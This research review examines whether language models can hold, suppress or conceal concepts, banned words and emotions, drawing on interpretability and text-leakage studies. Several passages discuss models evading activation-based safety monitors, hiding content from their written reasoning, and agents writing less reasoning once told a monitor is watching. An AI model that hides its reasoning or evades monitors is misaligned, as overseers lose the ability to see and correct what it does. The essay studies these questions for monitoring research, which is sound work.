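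People can choose to reappraise early or to hold back an expression late, but a model seems unable to choose the depth at which it represents a concept. If its concealment resembles one strategy more than the other, that is probably because of how training shaped its layers rather than anything it does on request.

To rank the models, the researchers rescale each of the six measures so that 0.5 means no control and 1 means full control. They then take the geometric mean, double it and subtract 1. Llama 3.1 8B has rescaled values of about 0.93, 0.57, 1.00, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.50. Their geometric mean is 0.77, which gives an overall score of 0.54. This is the highest score of the 25 models, though Llama 3.1 8B is one of the smaller and weaker ones. GPT-OSS 120B has the lowest score, 0.06.

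Newer models in most families score lower than their predecessors, much as Lindsey found larger gaps in older Claude models. But in two Olmo models, the overall control score rose during training, from 0.09–0.23 early on to about 0.4 at the end, although no stage of training was designed to increase it.

Kowalski and colleagues suggest that control in recent models may have moved into forms that their measures don't capture, such as the representations that the Jacobian lens reads. In partial support of this, Gurnee and colleagues found that larger Claude models were generally better at bringing a concept into the list of words they were ready to say. They also found that this part of a concept accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in its ordinary direction, so it could change considerably without much effect on a projection. A low score on the benchmark therefore doesn't necessarily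 mean that GPT-OSS can't hold a concept.

Researchers care about this kind of control partly because a model might use it to evade safety monitors that read activations. The evidence on whether current models can do this is mixed.

### Holding a concept during a harder task

Copying a sentence is about the easiest task for a language model, so it leaves plenty of room to think about an unrelated concept such as bread. When Kowalski and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B polynomial problems, thinking about a concept did not lower its accuracy at any level of difficulty. The test used 800 problems and 30 concepts, so a substantial drop would have been hard to miss.

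The problems may have interfered with the concept, though. Its lead over the 29 concepts that the prompt did not mention shrank by about 0.026 units of d′ with each step up in difficulty, but the uncertainty interval ran from a fall of 0.043 to a rise of 0.011. The lead clearly shrank for 13 of the 30 concepts, clearly grew for 2 and could have gone either way for 15. Part of the loss came from the unmentioned concepts becoming more active as the problems got harder, rather than from the mentioned concept becoming less active.

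Gurnee and colleagues found stronger signs of competition when the model had to do both tasks silently. Their model copied a sentence while holding two things in mind. Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, appeared at the same tokens about as often as expected by chance (46 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent in a shuffled comparison). A concept and a sum shared a token only 9 per cent of the time, against 29 per cent expected by chance. The sum was disrupted more than the concept. Its answer reached the top five words somewhere in the sentence on 95 per cent of trials when the model did the sum alone, and on 72 per cent when the model also had to hold a concept.

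The two experiments probably disagree because Gemma could write out its working, while the other model had to calculate while copying text about a painting. Gurnee and colleagues similarly report that removing the words a model is ready to say from its residual stream harms its performance on maths problems much less if it can write down its steps. People also find long division easier on paper than in their heads. To test whether concealment impairs a model's performance on a second task, experimenters should therefore choose a task that the model can't work out in writing.

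### From holding to hiding

The copying task fixes every word in advance, so a concept could appear in the text only as a copying error. Kowalski and colleagues discarded inaccurate copies, which left over 99 per cent of the trials for both GPT-OSS models but only 68 per cent for Olmo 3 7B. Some of the discarded copies may have been inaccurate because the concept got into the text. If so, the remaining trials overstate how well the models can hold a concept without it affecting what they write.

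The task also involves no prior tendency for the model to resist. When the model copies a sentence about a photograph, its only tendency to mention aquariums comes from the prompt.

Gurnee and colleagues used a different task that comes closer to testing whether a model can hold back an answer. They gave the model a sentence that implies a country without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Then they asked it to name either the country the sentence described or a country it did *not* describe. In the second case, "France" is the obvious word, and the model has to avoid it. They used 63 such items, for which the model normally answered both questions correctly, and removed the direction for the implied answer at different depths in the model.

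Removing the France direction in the later layers made the model less likely to answer "France" to either question, as expected if those layers prepare the word for output. Removing it in earlier layers, between about 38 and 54 per cent of the way through, had hardly any effect on naming the country, but made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" when it was supposed to name somewhere else. Removing another country's direction instead had a significantly smaller effect.

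So the model could name France without this early representation, but needed it to avoid naming France. This is better evidence for something like expressive suppression than a silent representation is, because the active concept helps keep itself out of the answer. It also recalls Wegner's point that avoiding a thought requires some way of checking for it. However, the model only had to avoid one word in one short answer, and it had plenty of other countries to choose from. A longer text would give it many more chances to use a banned word.

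## Does a forbidden word stay active inside the model?

Users who want a model to leave something out usually just tell it so, without otherwise restricting what it writes. Ramnauth and Scassellati provide the main evidence on what then happens inside the model. They conclude that the forbidden concept stays active even when the text never names it. But a ban has to name or describe what it forbids, so some of the activity they measured may come from the words of the ban.

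### Five versions of each prompt

Ramnauth and Scassellati chose 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm, and wrote 136 contexts in which one of them might come up, such as "Describe an arctic environment." They gave Llama-3.1-8B each context in five versions, one of which had no added instruction. For the arctic context, the other four told the model to include a white bear, not to mention a white bear, not to mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions, or not to mention something unrelated, such as flowers.

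For every concept and layer, the researchers trained a probe to tell prompts that evoked the concept from similar prompts that didn't. A probe needs a single vector, but a text has one vector per token, so they tried averaging the vectors over all the tokens, averaging over only the concept's tokens, and using only the last token's vector. On held-out prompts, the probes had average AUCs between 0.86 and 0.92.

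The table shows the scores for the concept's own tokens. The last column is the index R from earlier, calculated with plain mention in place of open expression, so a value of 1 means the banned concept was as active as one the model was told to include.

| Layer | Absent | Banned | Mentioned | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.219 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 | 1.01 |
| 8 | 0.157 | 0.816 | 0.883 | 0.91 |
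| 12 | 0.140 | 0.830 | 0.903 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 0.260 | 0.829 | 0.895 | 0.90 |
| 24 | 0.224 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 0.258 | 0.846 | 0.870 | 0.96 |

By this measure, a ban removes at most about a tenth of what a mention adds. The true reduction could be larger, because probe scores can't exceed 1, which compresses differences near the top of the scale. Averaging over all tokens gave similar results. At layer 1, where the ban had the largest effect, the average scores were 0.160 for absent concepts, 0.792 for banned ones and 0.761 for mentioned ones.

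Ramnauth and Scassellati report that mentioned concepts score somewhat higher than banned ones, and banned ones score far higher than absent ones. This is evidence that a banned concept stays active, but they acknowledge that it isn't the stronger white bear effect, in which a ban would make the concept more active than a plain mention does.

One of their readings does look like the stronger effect: with the last token alone, banned concepts scored 0.667 at layer 3 and mentioned ones only 0.366. But the ban ends with the concept ("Do not mention white bear"), while the instruction to include it ends with "in the description". If the last token belongs to the prompt, the probe is reading the word "bear" in one case and the word "description" in the other. That would also explain why mentioned concepts scored no higher than absent ones, which got 0.389. The gap between banned and absent concepts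 shrank in deeper layers.

### Is the probe just reading the ban?

The same worry applies to the other two methods. When the text obeys the ban, the concept's tokens can appear only in the prompt. It is less clear whether the average over all tokens includes the prompt. Ramnauth and Scassellati describe recording activations at each step of generation, but also say they average over every token except padding, which would include the prompt.

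Including even a short prompt in the average can make a banned concept appear to stay active during the reply when it does not. Suppose a 20-token prompt contains the two tokens of "white bear" and the reply is also 20 tokens long. If those two tokens each have a projection of 10 onto the bear direction and every other token has a projection of 0, the average projection is 0.5 over the prompt and reply together, but 0 over the reply alone.

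The indirect ban goes some way towards answering this objection, since it never uses the concept's name. Ramnauth and Scassellati tested it on three models, averaging over all tokens and layers:

| Model | Absent | Indirectly banned | Mentioned | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.138 | 0.553 | 0.772 | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.088 | 0.459 | 0.550 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 0.131 | 0.537 | 0.708 | 0.70 |

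The scores for indirect bans are lower than for direct bans but still far above those for absent concepts, so the probes aren't simply matching a word. However, a model that understands the description of a large white mammal living in arctic regions should represent a polar bear while reading it. The main objection therefore remains, that the probes may be detecting what the prompt describes rather than an effect of the ban. A better control would give the model the same description with an instruction to include the animal.

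The unrelated ban could have shown whether a prohibition of any kind raises the scores, but Ramnauth and Scassellati report no probe scores for it. They use it only in their analyses of attention and the finished texts.

I think the results show that a model told not to mention a bear represents the concept of a bear when it reads the instruction. The comparison with a person hiding something requires that concept to stay active while the model writes, and the results don't show this.

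### Attention to the banned word

Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the model paid less attention to a concept's tokens when the concept was banned than when it was mentioned, on average about 1.0 per cent of its attention compared with 1.2 per cent. They had expected the opposite, since a model that keeps checking its text against the ban might pay extra attention to the banned word.

Some attention heads instead gave the concept more attention under a ban. The largest increase was 6.8 percentage points of a head's attention, in layer 14, and the ten heads with the largest increases were all in layers 8 to 15. These increases are too consistent across prompts to be due to chance, even with about a thousand heads to choose from. The position of the word is again a more likely problem, because a head that attends more to recent tokens will give more attention to a concept at the end of the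 prompt than to one in the middle.

Comparing the direct ban with the unrelated one should help separate attention to a forbidden concept from the general effect of being forbidden something. But this comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts, presumably because a prompt that bans flowers contains no bear to attend to unless the model happens to write about one. Overall attention did not differ significantly between the two bans. The same layer-14 head again showed the largest increase, but its p-value of 0.006 is weak evidence when there are a thousand heads to test.

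### Traces in the finished text

Ramnauth and Scassellati removed the texts that named the banned concept from their analysis of direct bans, so none of the remaining texts name it. If all 33 texts they left out broke the ban, the model named the concept in 8 per cent of texts, only slightly less often than with no ban (10 per cent). The model used the concept's name in only 48 per cent of texts when told to include it.

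The remaining texts were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than texts written with no ban, by 0.012 on a similarity scale (*d* = 0.23). If the differences are normally distributed, the text written under the ban was closer in about 59 of every 100 pairs. Asking for the concept had ten times the effect. The shift toward the banned concept was strongest for knives, passwords and self-harm. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care.

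This is weak evidence that a hidden concept is influencing the text, because texts written under an unrelated ban were even closer to the concept. In the self-harm example, a model that detects a sensitive subject may write about safety because that is a good response to the subject, not because the hidden concept is affecting what it writes.

### Why the copying task gives a different answer

Kowalski and colleagues found that telling a model not to think about bread during the copying task left the concept close to baseline. *Internal State Control Is a General Property of LLMs* replicated this result on 14 open models. Kowalski and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, as did Ramnauth and Scassellati, so the choice of model can't fully explain their disagreement.

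The biggest difference is that studies of the copying task examine only the tokens in the sentence the model writes, not those in the ban. The tasks also differ in how closely the forbidden concept relates to the topic. Polar bears are an obvious association when a model describes the Arctic, but bread has no connection to a sentence about a crowded bus. Finally, "don't mention" allows the model to represent the concept internally, while "don't think about" does not.

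*Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B*, a forum post, shows that the method of summarising also matters. It used the copying task with three kinds of prompt, which told the model to think about a concept, told it not to, or never mentioned the concept. A second model turned the activations at each copied token into a written description, and a third scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the description referred to the concept.

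| Prompt | Average over tokens | Average of each sentence's highest token |
|---|---|---|
| Think about it | 54.4 | 91.4 |
| Don't think about it | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| No mention | 0.04 | 0.2 |

The average for "don't think" is close to zero, but the concept occasionally appears at single tokens. A study that averages over the sentence will therefore report almost nothing, while one that looks for the concept at each token will find it more often. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues counted a concept as present if it ranked first among the words the model was ready to output at even one token in one layer. This may partly explain why they found it about as often after "don't think" as after a plain mention.

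| Study | Tokens read | Measure | Result under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramnauth and Scassellati | Probably include the prompt | Average probe score | Far above absent, usually a little below mentioned |
| Kowalski and colleagues | Copied sentence | Average projection | About the same as baseline |
| *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* | Copied sentence | Average and highest score | Near zero on average, with brief spikes |
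| Gurnee and colleagues | Copied sentence | Appearance at any token or layer | About the same as mentioned |

These results are compatible. A banned concept is strongly active where the model reads the ban, mostly inactive while the model writes about something else, and occasionally active at a single token. Of the five things that could happen to Dana's anger, this pattern looks most like retrieval, with absence between the moments of activity.

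The model could also be recoding the forbidden word. A reader commenting on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, Kowalski and colleagues' post presenting their benchmark, points out that a model told not to think about bread might represent "avoid bread" along a different direction from bread as a topic. Four results from the Gemma experiment suggest that the model keeps track of the ban in some form. In one of them, the model paraphrased the sentence it was asked to copy when that sentence contained the banned word, so that "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" became "Warm material was progressing within the heated compartment."

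### When the forbidden word is the obvious answer

A model copying a sentence about a bus can easily avoid the word "bread." Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested bans that are much harder to follow, using 2,500 questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of France. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered each question with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. Rana took all the readings at the point where the model chooses its answer, so they can't include the tokens of the ban, although the model can still attend to them.

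The ban failed in 5 per cent of samples when the model's probability of giving the word without a ban was below 0.2, and in 44 per cent when it was 0.8 or more. To see where successes and failures diverged, Rana applied the model's final prediction step at each of its 28 layers. The expected word had almost no probability until layer 22. Without the ban, the probability of its first token then rose to 0.93 or 0.94 by the final layer. With the ban, it rose to 0.86 in failures, but in successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22.

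That rise and fall is what blocking should produce, and it is much better evidence than a high probe score averaged over a prompt. Rana also tested it causally by copying activations from the run without the ban into the run with the ban, one layer at a time. Copying them after the last layer simply restores the original answer, and in successes it raised the word's probability by 0.38. Copying them after layer 25 raised it by no more than 0.07. The last two layers must therefore be able to recreate at least four fifths of the ban's effect on their own, by attending to the instruction.

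The match with expressive suppression is imperfect. Even when the model avoided the forbidden word, its last layer added support for the word, though less than when the model failed (9.7 units from the layer's second step, compared with 12.4). So the model may be cutting short its preparation of the word as much as suppressing it afterward. The experiment also covers only one model and one-word answers.

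Dana's email is probably closer to these questions than to the copying task. Six weeks of leaking and unanswered messages make angry words likely, much as "the capital of France" makes "Paris" likely, so the model has angry words to block when it writes a polite email.

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared banning words with directly reducing the activity of the corresponding concepts inside the model. It tested Gemma 3 4B on the game of Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related ones. The model obeyed the rules in 34.0 per cent of descriptions when it wasn't told which words were forbidden, 91.2 per cent when the prompt listed them, and 55.7 per cent when the researchers instead steered it away from the forbidden concepts. If bans worked mainly by making a concept less active, steering should have worked about as well as listing the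 words, so the result fits the idea that a ban does something else. But the researchers steered with a single internal feature for each word, and may have chosen features with little influence on what the model writes.

### Does a ban make the word more likely?

Rana's experiment found an effect that resembled the white bear effect. The ban made the forbidden word *more* likely in about 16 per cent of all questions (27 per cent of failures and 13 per cent of successes). Rana counted any increase, so some may be tiny. More importantly, the prompt without the ban doesn't contain the word. Language models give extra probability to words that appear in the prompt, even random ones, so naming the word may be enough to explain the increase.

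Extra attention to the forbidden word does not explain the failures. The model attended more to the word than to "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures, but also in 93 per cent of successes. The first version of Rana's paper included no check of the successes.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* tested nine models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on 5,000 prompts, with filler text between the ban and the measurement. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, bans "sheep", and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The filler was related to the topic, as in this example, grammatical but nearly empty, or a repetition of the earlier text.

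The forbidden word was much more likely just after the ban than after a long filler, a difference the paper calls rebound. In every model except GPT-OSS-20B, this difference halved within the first quarter of the range of filler lengths. It had to approach zero as the filler grew, because the baseline is the same ban followed by the longest fillers. The original abstract says that rebound grows with longer fillers, which is hard to reconcile with this decline, and a later version omits that claim.

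A simpler explanation is that a model is most likely to repeat a word soon after reading it. The prompts without a ban never mention sheep, so comparing against them can't separate the effect of forbidding the word from the effect of naming it. Several of the nine models, including GPT-2 Small, also had no training in following instructions, so a rebound in those models can't come from a failed attempt to obey the ban, as it did in Wegner's students. Of two models that do have that training, GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed a clear one.

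Summed across all filler lengths, the rebound was larger after related text than after repetition in seven of the nine models, and nearly equal in the other two. A passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" a more natural next word whether or not anyone has banned it, so this difference may not be comparable to the effect of mental load in people.

Switching off attention heads in Llama-3-8B-Instruct showed that 15 to 20 of them accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound. The heads that held the forbidden word back most strongly were in layers 8 to 13, and those that promoted it most strongly were in layers 12 to 17. Ramnauth and Scassellati found ban-sensitive heads at similar depths in a closely related model, but nobody has checked whether they are the same heads. In Qwen, the ban took effect in much later layers, but Rana measured only the position where the model answers, and heads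 in the middle layers might act earlier in the prompt.

Some researchers explain the persistence of forbidden content by analogy with Wegner's monitoring process. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that a model told not to reveal an answer has to keep the answer represented to check each token against it, which pulls the text towards the answer even when the model never states it. It recommends giving the model an outline to follow instead, which is a little like Wegner giving his students a red Volkswagen to think about. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with countries, removing the early representation of France made the model worse at avoiding "France", which supports part of this account. If models do monitor in this way, a banned word should also stay more active than one the model has merely read. Researchers could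 test this by giving a model the same filler text after "Do not mention sheep" and after a sentence that simply mentions sheep, then comparing how active "sheep" is during the filler.

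## What slips out of a model's text, and what does concealment cost it?

A banned word can be nearly inactive through most of a text and still shape it, because the model may settle what a story is about by attending to the prompt just once. The model might write the word, or it might avoid the word but drift towards the subject or the tone, as when Dana's email thanks the landlord for his time and then lists the date of every unanswered message. A reasoning model might also write "Dana is furious" in its reasoning before a friendly email, which counts as leakage only if the instruction covered the reasoning too.

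*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), a study of how reasoning models handle conflicting instructions, describes a case in which a model broke a ban it had just stated correctly in its reasoning. The developer's instructions gave the model the access code "noragrets" and told it never to put the code in a response. When a user asked for pseudocode describing those instructions, the model noted in its reasoning that the access code must not appear, then wrote pseudocode that included it.

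### Stories written around a secret word

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked for a short story. They told the models not to mention the word, refer to it or hint at it. A reader, usually another copy of the same model, then saw two stories with different secrets and had to pick the one whose secret was a given word. Guessing would be right half the time.

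No story contained its secret word, but the subject was often recognizable. Claude Sonnet 4.6, told to hide the word "violin", described "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and had its heroine tighten the strings and draw a bow across them. In a harder test, the reader had up to 20 guesses and no list of options, and identified the word in 45 of 210 trials.

| Model | Right story picked, "don't reveal" | Right story picked, "avoid all associations" | Exact word named, "don't reveal" |
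|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% | 8 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% | 14 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% | 13 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% | 8 of 30 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% | 1 of 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% | 0 of 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% | 1 of 30 |

Each percentage comes from about 420 choices, but it is less precise than that number suggests, because the choices reuse the same 15 stories, one per secret, and a single odd story can move the score a good deal. GPT-5.4 always matched "entropy" to the right story and never matched "bracket". The general pattern is more secure, because the four models at the top of the table still scored between 60 and 70 per cent when Holtzman and West switched to nouns sampled from a frequency list.

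Some of this leakage would happen without any instruction to conceal. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant details in a prompt influenced what 13 models wrote, even though nobody had told the models to conceal anything. They called this semantic leakage. In one example from Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, GPT-4o was told that a man was a doctor and gave his favourite song as "Stayin' Alive".

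Holtzman and West therefore included a version that gave the model a word without mentioning secrecy. In that version, readers picked the right story 97 to 100 per cent of the time for four of the five models compared. Asking Sonnet for secrecy cut readers' accuracy from about 97 to 70.5 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the share of the lead over guessing that remained, which is the index R applied to text, is (70.5 − 50) / (97 − 50), or 0.44. For Opus, accuracy was 78 per cent with or without the request, so R is 1.

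A trace in the text need not come from anything the model attributes to the character. *Guilt by Association* (2026) gave models prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is" and found that the mention of koalas influenced the answer about Michael. Dana's email might be cold just because the word "furious" is somewhere in the prompt. One control would be to describe a neighbour as furious, leave out Dana's mood, and see whether her email is as cold as before.

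### Writing away from the secret

Holtzman and West also tried a stronger instruction, to avoid any theme, image or wording associated with the secret. For every model except DeepSeek, readers then picked the wrong story most of the time. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who throws a plate at the kitchen wall and speeds off in his car, so a reader looking for patience would choose the other story. A score of 25 per cent reveals as much as one of 75 if the reader knows to reverse the choice.

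Holtzman and West conclude that models can't be neutral about a secret, but this instruction rules out neutrality. Suppose the secret is "violin" and one story in ten would ordinarily mention music. A model that follows the instruction perfectly will avoid everything associated with violins, including music, so its stories will look less like "violin" than other stories do. To be neutral, it would have to mention music as often as it would with no secret, which the instruction forbids.

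In Ekman and Friesen's terms, this avoidance is closer to a deception clue than to leakage. Readers who already know the word can use it to tell two stories apart, but readers who had to name the word did so in only 2 of 210 trials. Telling readers to look for conspicuous gaps raised their accuracy above chance for only two of the six models tested this way, Opus (59.5 per cent) and Grok 4 (69.8 per cent).

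Avoidance may also have made the stories less varied. Under the stronger instruction, Sonnet set ten or eleven of its 15 stories in a lighthouse. When the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. But Sonnet may choose lighthouses just as often when it has no secret to hide, and checking this would require counting the settings of those stories too.

### What affects how much gets through

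Leakage depends on how much the model has to make up. Short jokes showed none, partly because Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, which were nearly as long as the stories, only Llama 4 leaked clearly. Dana's prompt fixes the subject of her email, so any leakage would have to come through tone and the choice of details, and these experiments provide little evidence about either.

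The length of a trace is also a poor guide to how long the secret was active. Once a story opens in a violin shop, the strings and the bow follow from the setting, so a model that retrieved the secret only once, while choosing that setting, could leave a trace throughout all 450 words.

Larger models leaked more. In the Llama family, readers did no better than chance with stories from models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, but reached 84 per cent accuracy with a 70-billion model. In the Gemma 3 family, accuracy was 59 per cent at 4 billion parameters and 83 to 84 per cent at 12 and 27 billion. This may be why Ramnauth and Scassellati, who used an 8-billion Llama, found a shift of only 0.012 towards the banned concept. However, some of the trend could come from poor reading if the small models read their own stories, as was usual in the experiment. Opus picked the right DeepSeek story 87 per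 cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for DeepSeek itself.

Holtzman and West also gave the models a second word to focus on instead of the secret. With Llama 4, accuracy for the secret fell to 51 per cent, and accuracy for the substitute was 71 per cent. Readers with free guesses never found both words in the same trial, which Holtzman and West take as a further sign that leakage follows attention. This is weak evidence, because readers found the secret in only 12 of 75 trials and the substitute in 9. If the two were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance of no overlap across all 75 trials.

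### What models disclose in their reasoning

A secret that stays out of the answer may still appear in the reasoning, so researchers have tested whether models can control what they write there. In 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published a benchmark for this called CoT-Control, after "chain of thought", the usual name for written reasoning. It gives models questions with rules about how to write their reasoning. According to the summary in *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026), models mostly broke the rules in their reasoning but readily followed such rules in their answers, and larger models had more control.

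Van Deventer and colleagues took eight rules from CoT-Control and from *ReasonIF* (2025), an earlier benchmark on which models had also broken rules in their reasoning, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. The average was 0.03 for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, 0.08 for Qwen3-32B and 0.50 for the much larger GLM-5.2.

These averages are a poor measure of concealment, because six of the eight rules require the model to add something, such as a number before each sentence, or to change its style, such as by writing in capitals. The other two require it to leave out a given word or avoid the first person. Across twelve models, those that did better on one of these two rules also tended to do better on the other (a rank correlation of 0.74), but slightly worse on the remaining six (−0.29 on average). A model that can't reason in capitals may therefore still be good at leaving things out. A model may also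 leave out a word only because it wouldn't have used it anyway.

An instruction can affect a model even when the model fails to follow it. For four of the rules about form, the instruction made compliant opening words more likely, but their combined probability stayed below 0.25 per cent. In *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025), where the task was to begin the reasoning with a set sentence, only two of the open models did so more than half the time, and only slightly more. Some of the others, including Qwen3-14B, put the sentence at the start of the answer instead.

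In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. One of its tests applied instructed concealment to models' reasoning by asking them to leave specified content out of it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, recent models did this better than earlier ones but had trouble keeping it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only what models do when explicitly asked, and gave no figures for how often they conceal content this way in ordinary use.

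The effect of training is less clear. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can increase control over written reasoning, as can training on model-generated text. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2026) tested models on maths problems with extra instructions and reports that reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning often makes them worse at following instructions, especially when they write at length. Both findings could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards.

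### What would count as effort?

Since a model does about the same amount of computation for every token, any extra effort to conceal something would have to show up in what it writes. The model might get more answers wrong, write longer reasoning or gradually get worse at keeping the secret.

Longer texts offer more chances to slip, which could explain why models had trouble over tens of thousands of words even if their control didn't weaken. Suppose a model has a constant 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the ban at each word. It will get through 1,000 words without a slip about 90 per cent of the time, but through 30,000 words only about 5 per cent of the time. To show that control declines, researchers would have to find that slips become more frequent per word as the text goes on.

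The evidence on accuracy is thin, and none of it measures how much accuracy a model loses when particular content is banned. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* found that simple ways of making models more obedient also made them reason less well, but that result concerns following instructions in general. *ReasonIF* found that models followed instructions in their reasoning better where they were also more accurate. That might mean that hard problems make models follow instructions less well, though a correlation can't establish it. Gemma lost no measurable accuracy in the polynomial test, but it was only holding a concept rather than hiding one.

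Measuring how much concealment lowers a model's performance would take at least three conditions. A model might solve 80 per cent of a set of problems with no extra instruction, 75 per cent when it has to avoid an irrelevant word, and 73 per cent when it has to hide Dana's anger. The first drop of 5 points would come from having an extra rule to follow, so only the further drop of 2 points could come from concealing the anger.

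The result is harder to interpret if the ban covers something the model needs. A model that can't write down an intermediate sum may become less accurate even if leaving the sum out takes no effort. Unchanged accuracy would be ambiguous too, because some models can work out a lot without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. A fair test of such a model needs problems that it can't solve without written working.

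Reasoning length has a similar flaw as a measure of effort. 凤凰网科技 also describes tests in which AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after OpenAI told them a monitor was watching. If concealment took more thought but also led the model to write less of it down, the length could stay the same.

### Telling the outcomes apart

In people, impaired memory is modest evidence of expressive suppression, while leakage, meaning signs of the hidden state that slip out, barely helps to distinguish suppression from reappraisal. In models, leakage is more useful than impaired performance, because a researcher can compare hundreds of emails from prompts that differ by a single sentence, and because a model may be able to block even a strong state without performing any worse.

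The stories show that the secret had some influence on most of these models. They can't show whether a model kept the secret active and blocked it, represented it in another form, or looked it up when it needed an idea. Holtzman and West used the models through commercial services and could examine only the text.

The stories also don't show what reappraisal would look like, since there is nothing about a violin to reappraise. For Dana, readers would compare emails from the conceal prompt with emails from the reframe prompt, without knowing which is which. Blocking and replacement predict irritation in the first set and sympathy in the second. But the reframe prompt mentions that the landlord has been in hospital, and semantic leakage alone could produce a line wishing him a quick recovery. So the conceal prompt would have to mention the hospital too, without offering it as a reason to be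 less angry.

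## Is a hidden emotion still readable inside the model?

Readers can tell that a secret influenced a story, but not how the model processed the secret while writing. Sofroniew and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations as it processed dialogues in which a character hides an emotion, and they could usually tell which emotion it was. But the model seems to represent a hidden emotion differently from one expressed openly, and they found no clear sign that the emotion stays active in the model throughout a conversation, as anger would in a person.

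### What the emotion directions respond to

The 171 emotion directions come from stories about characters who felt each emotion. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onward, because the emotion might not be apparent before then. They took most of their readings about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

A direction built this way could respond to the plots of the stories rather than their emotions, so Sofroniew and colleagues tried the directions on other text. In one test, a user mentions taking different doses of Tylenol. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" direction became more active and the "calm" direction less so. Only the dose changed, so vocabulary alone is a poor explanation for this result. In another test, the researchers steered the model with a direction and asked it, "What just happened?" The model sometimes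 took on the tone of the emotion but didn't bring up events from the stories.

Other models have similar directions. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, rebuilt all 171 directions in Gemma 2 27B, which was not trained as an assistant. In both models, the main difference between the directions was how pleasant the emotion is, and this matched human ratings well (correlations of 0.81 in Sonnet and 0.72 in Gemma). The second difference, how intense the emotion is, matched human ratings about equally well in both models. But in Gemma it appeared only in later layers and only with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found that emotion directions from one dataset work almost as well on another.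 Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, report similar structure across eight datasets in five languages.

Readings at single tokens are less reliable. Hollowell ran the Gemma directions over 47,274 documents and looked at the token where each direction peaked. For 90 of the 171 directions, the peak fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a word like "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often, so part of the problem is unrelated to emotion. Among the documents that activated a direction most, 148 contained the name of its emotion, but the peak fell on that word in only nine of them. The passages around the peaks did mostly express the matching emotion.

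This makes retrieval harder to detect, because it should appear as short peaks. A jump in the anger reading at one comma in Dana's email would be weak evidence by itself. It would be stronger evidence if the reading at the same comma in the same sentence were low when the prompt didn't mention her fury.

### How long does an emotion last?

Sofroniew and colleagues call the emotion directions local because they mostly follow what is relevant at that point in the text. For example, when a user sends an excited message and the model gives a measured answer, the "calm" direction is active only during the answer.

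Some of the earlier emotion carries over. In one pair of prompts, a user says that married life has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes a big anniversary party in the same words. In early layers, the activations differ most at "hard" or "good" and hardly at all during the party description. In late layers, activation along the "happy" direction stays higher in the "really good" version. The difference is largest at the word "throwing", stays small through the rest of the description, and grows again just before the model replies.

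The description is identical in both prompts, so its words can't explain the difference. In Dana's case, a plain sentence about where the leak is would have a little more anger in the late layers than if she were calm. But neither prompt asks the model to hide anything, so the result only shows that an emotion can influence how a model processes neutral words.

The model may be retrieving the earlier emotion through attention, but the researchers infer this only from when the directions become active. A more direct test would block attention from the party back to "hard" or "good" and check whether the difference disappears. The mechanism matters because a model that retrieves anger at three points in an email has anger to hold back only at those points, whereas a person has to hold it back throughout.

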